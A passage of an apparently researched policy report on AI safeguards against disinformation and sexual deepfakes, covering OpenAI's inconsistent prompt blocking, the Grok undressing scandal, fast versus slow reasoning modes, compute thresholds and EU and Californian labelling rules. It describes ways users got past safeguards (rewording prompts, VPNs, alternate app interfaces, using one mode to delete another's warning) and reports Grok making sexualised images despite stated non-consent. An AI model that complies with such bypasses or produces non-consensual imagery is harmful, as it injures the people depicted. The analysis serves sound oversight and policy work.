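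When OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a reworded version only 25 per cent of the time, whereas Stability AI made the same decision about both versions in 96 per cent of cases. A user could therefore often get past OpenAI's block by rephrasing, but the resulting picture usually showed a generic politician.

### Grok's limits by subscription and country

In January 2026, X and xAI limited Grok's image tools by subscription and then by country, after users of X had been asking Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says at least 23,000 images sexualised children.

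Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* that the first response, in place by 9 January, was to let only paying subscribers make images with Grok. Critics called this "insulting" and "not effective". According to the German broadcaster DW, the aim was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. A subscriber with a name and a bank card on file is easier to trace, which might deter some people. But paying for Grok does not make an image less harmful or mean that the person in it has consented.

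According to the technology site TechSpot, the limit also applied only when people replied publicly to Grok. Users without a subscription could still edit images on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the app.

Later that month, X announced a broader rule that barred all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing. X also blocked the generation of such pictures in countries where they are illegal. A limit by country can follow the law closely, but users can get around it with a VPN, or make a picture where it is legal and post it where it is not. The person depicted may also live in a country that bans such pictures even if the user doesn't.

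On 26 January, the European Commission announced a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

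In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that journalists at *Wired* had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly. The images may have dated from before January, so they don't prove that Grok was still making such images.

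The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites more direct evidence from the autumn. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users explicitly told it that the person had not consented. Missing evidence about c can't explain this failure, because the users had supplied the fact that should have triggered the heaviest penalty. Either xAI had not trained the system to treat that fact as decisive, or the training had not worked.

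Vergnolle's account supports neglect as the explanation. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, and none of X's three annual risk reports had included an assessment of Grok. In October 2026 Ofcom, the British media regulator, moved on to deciding whether X had broken its legal duties. The European investigation was still open in early December.

### Fast and slow modes

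A penalty could also vary with how long a model reasons about a request. Many chatbots offer a fast mode and a slower, often more expensive one that reasons before answering. The Brennan Center found that the two could follow different rules. When it asked ChatGPT for the fake Homeland Security memo, a fast version removed the "fictional" mark, but another version refused to.

Ahmed reports that OpenAI had closed this gap by October. The fast version then drew a cartoon of the memo, and the slower one refused the request.

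Less reasoning might well weaken a safeguard. Deliberative alignment trains a model to recall the developer's rules while it reasons, and a model that answers almost at once has little time to do so. But the fast version may also have been a different model with different training, and a single memo isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, more reasoning did not reliably stop models from approving their own insecure code. A proper test would be to send the same requests to one model at several reasoning limits and count both the false reports it wrote and the harmless requests it refused.

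Developers have little reason to want a weaker penalty in fast mode, because the user chooses the mode. If the slow mode wrote the dam report 2.7 per cent of the time and the fast mode wrote it 17 per cent of the time, a propagandist would use the fast one. Users can also have one mode write a document with a warning and the other delete the warning. Developers can reduce this risk by including every reasoning limit in safety training and testing each one separately.

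### Small models and fine distinctions

A limited penalty requires a model to treat similar requests differently. A small model might not be able to do this, but the evidence so far is fairly encouraging. Jain and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model kept most of its five kinds of refusal separate. Kim and Kim greatly reduced false refusals in models of similar size just by rewording the training examples, so failures that seem to come from a model's small size can come from poor training examples instead.

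Neither result shows that small models do as well as large ones, since a fair comparison would require training both on the same examples and testing them on the same pairs of requests. A heavy penalty may also work poorly on small models. When Mohamadi and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at 20 points, their small Qwen model stopped answering altogether.

A larger model should be better at detecting when a user who claims to be a novelist never mentions a plot or a character, but its size wouldn't help it tell apart requests with identical wording.

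### Legal thresholds for training compute

Some laws place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, but not misinformation.

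A common estimate of a language model's training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 7 per cent of the European threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

The smaller of these two models is quite big enough to write disinformation, as Llama 3 8B usually did in the AI-TRAITS tests.

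Compute thresholds are even less suited to deepfakes. Stable Diffusion 1, an open-weight image generator from 2022, took 150,000 chip-hours to train, according to its developers. The chips perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the total was under 2 × 10²³ operations, less than 2 per cent of the European threshold. Teaching such a generator one woman's face takes 15 minutes. If a home machine performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a generous assumption, that comes to 9 × 10¹⁶ operations, about a hundred-millionth of the threshold.

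A compute threshold makes more sense for dangers that only the most capable models pose. It may also help somewhat against disinformation, since large commercial systems currently make the most convincing forged news graphics. But a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not cover most of the tools a forger needs.

### Duties that apply whatever the compute

European rules on marking and labelling apply to small models as well as large ones. They also avoid most of the difficulty with c, because a company always knows when its own system made a picture and can mark it as AI-made without guessing whether it is satire or propaganda.

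The European Commission says that professionals who publish deepfakes can't rely on the provider's hidden mark as a label, because the audience would need a tool to find it. The marking and labelling duties have applied in full since 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

The rule for text is narrower. Professionals must label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as review. The requirement depends on how the text was produced and reviewed, not on whether it is true. An automated news site would have to label its report about the dam, but a newspaper whose editor had examined the same report would not, even if the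 editor had missed that the dam was still standing.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These services must apply hidden labels, offer users a visible label and provide free detection tools. The Act exempts text, and lawmakers were already considering changes when it took effect, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

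Counting users indicates a service's reach better than counting computing operations, but it misses a generator that one person runs at home. Later stages of the Californian law partly address this. According to the National Law Review, they will cover websites that offer model weights for download, as well as large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned some AI systems because of what they can produce. The ban covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

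For adults, the ban depends on consent, which can't be determined from a photograph, so the law assesses the provider's precautions. A provider breaks it by designing a system to make sexual images of people without their consent, or by offering, without reasonable safeguards, a system that foreseeably produces them. A company could comply by keeping reliable records of consent, but it would be simpler to block all sexual images of real people, including those who had consented. The ban doesn't cover fake pictures of a mayor at a broken dam because they are not sexual.

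The rule on foreseeable misuse applies only if a system can produce the banned images "without requiring significant technical modification". The law's effect on open-weight generators will depend heavily on whether a small add-on file that takes 15 minutes to make counts as a significant modification.
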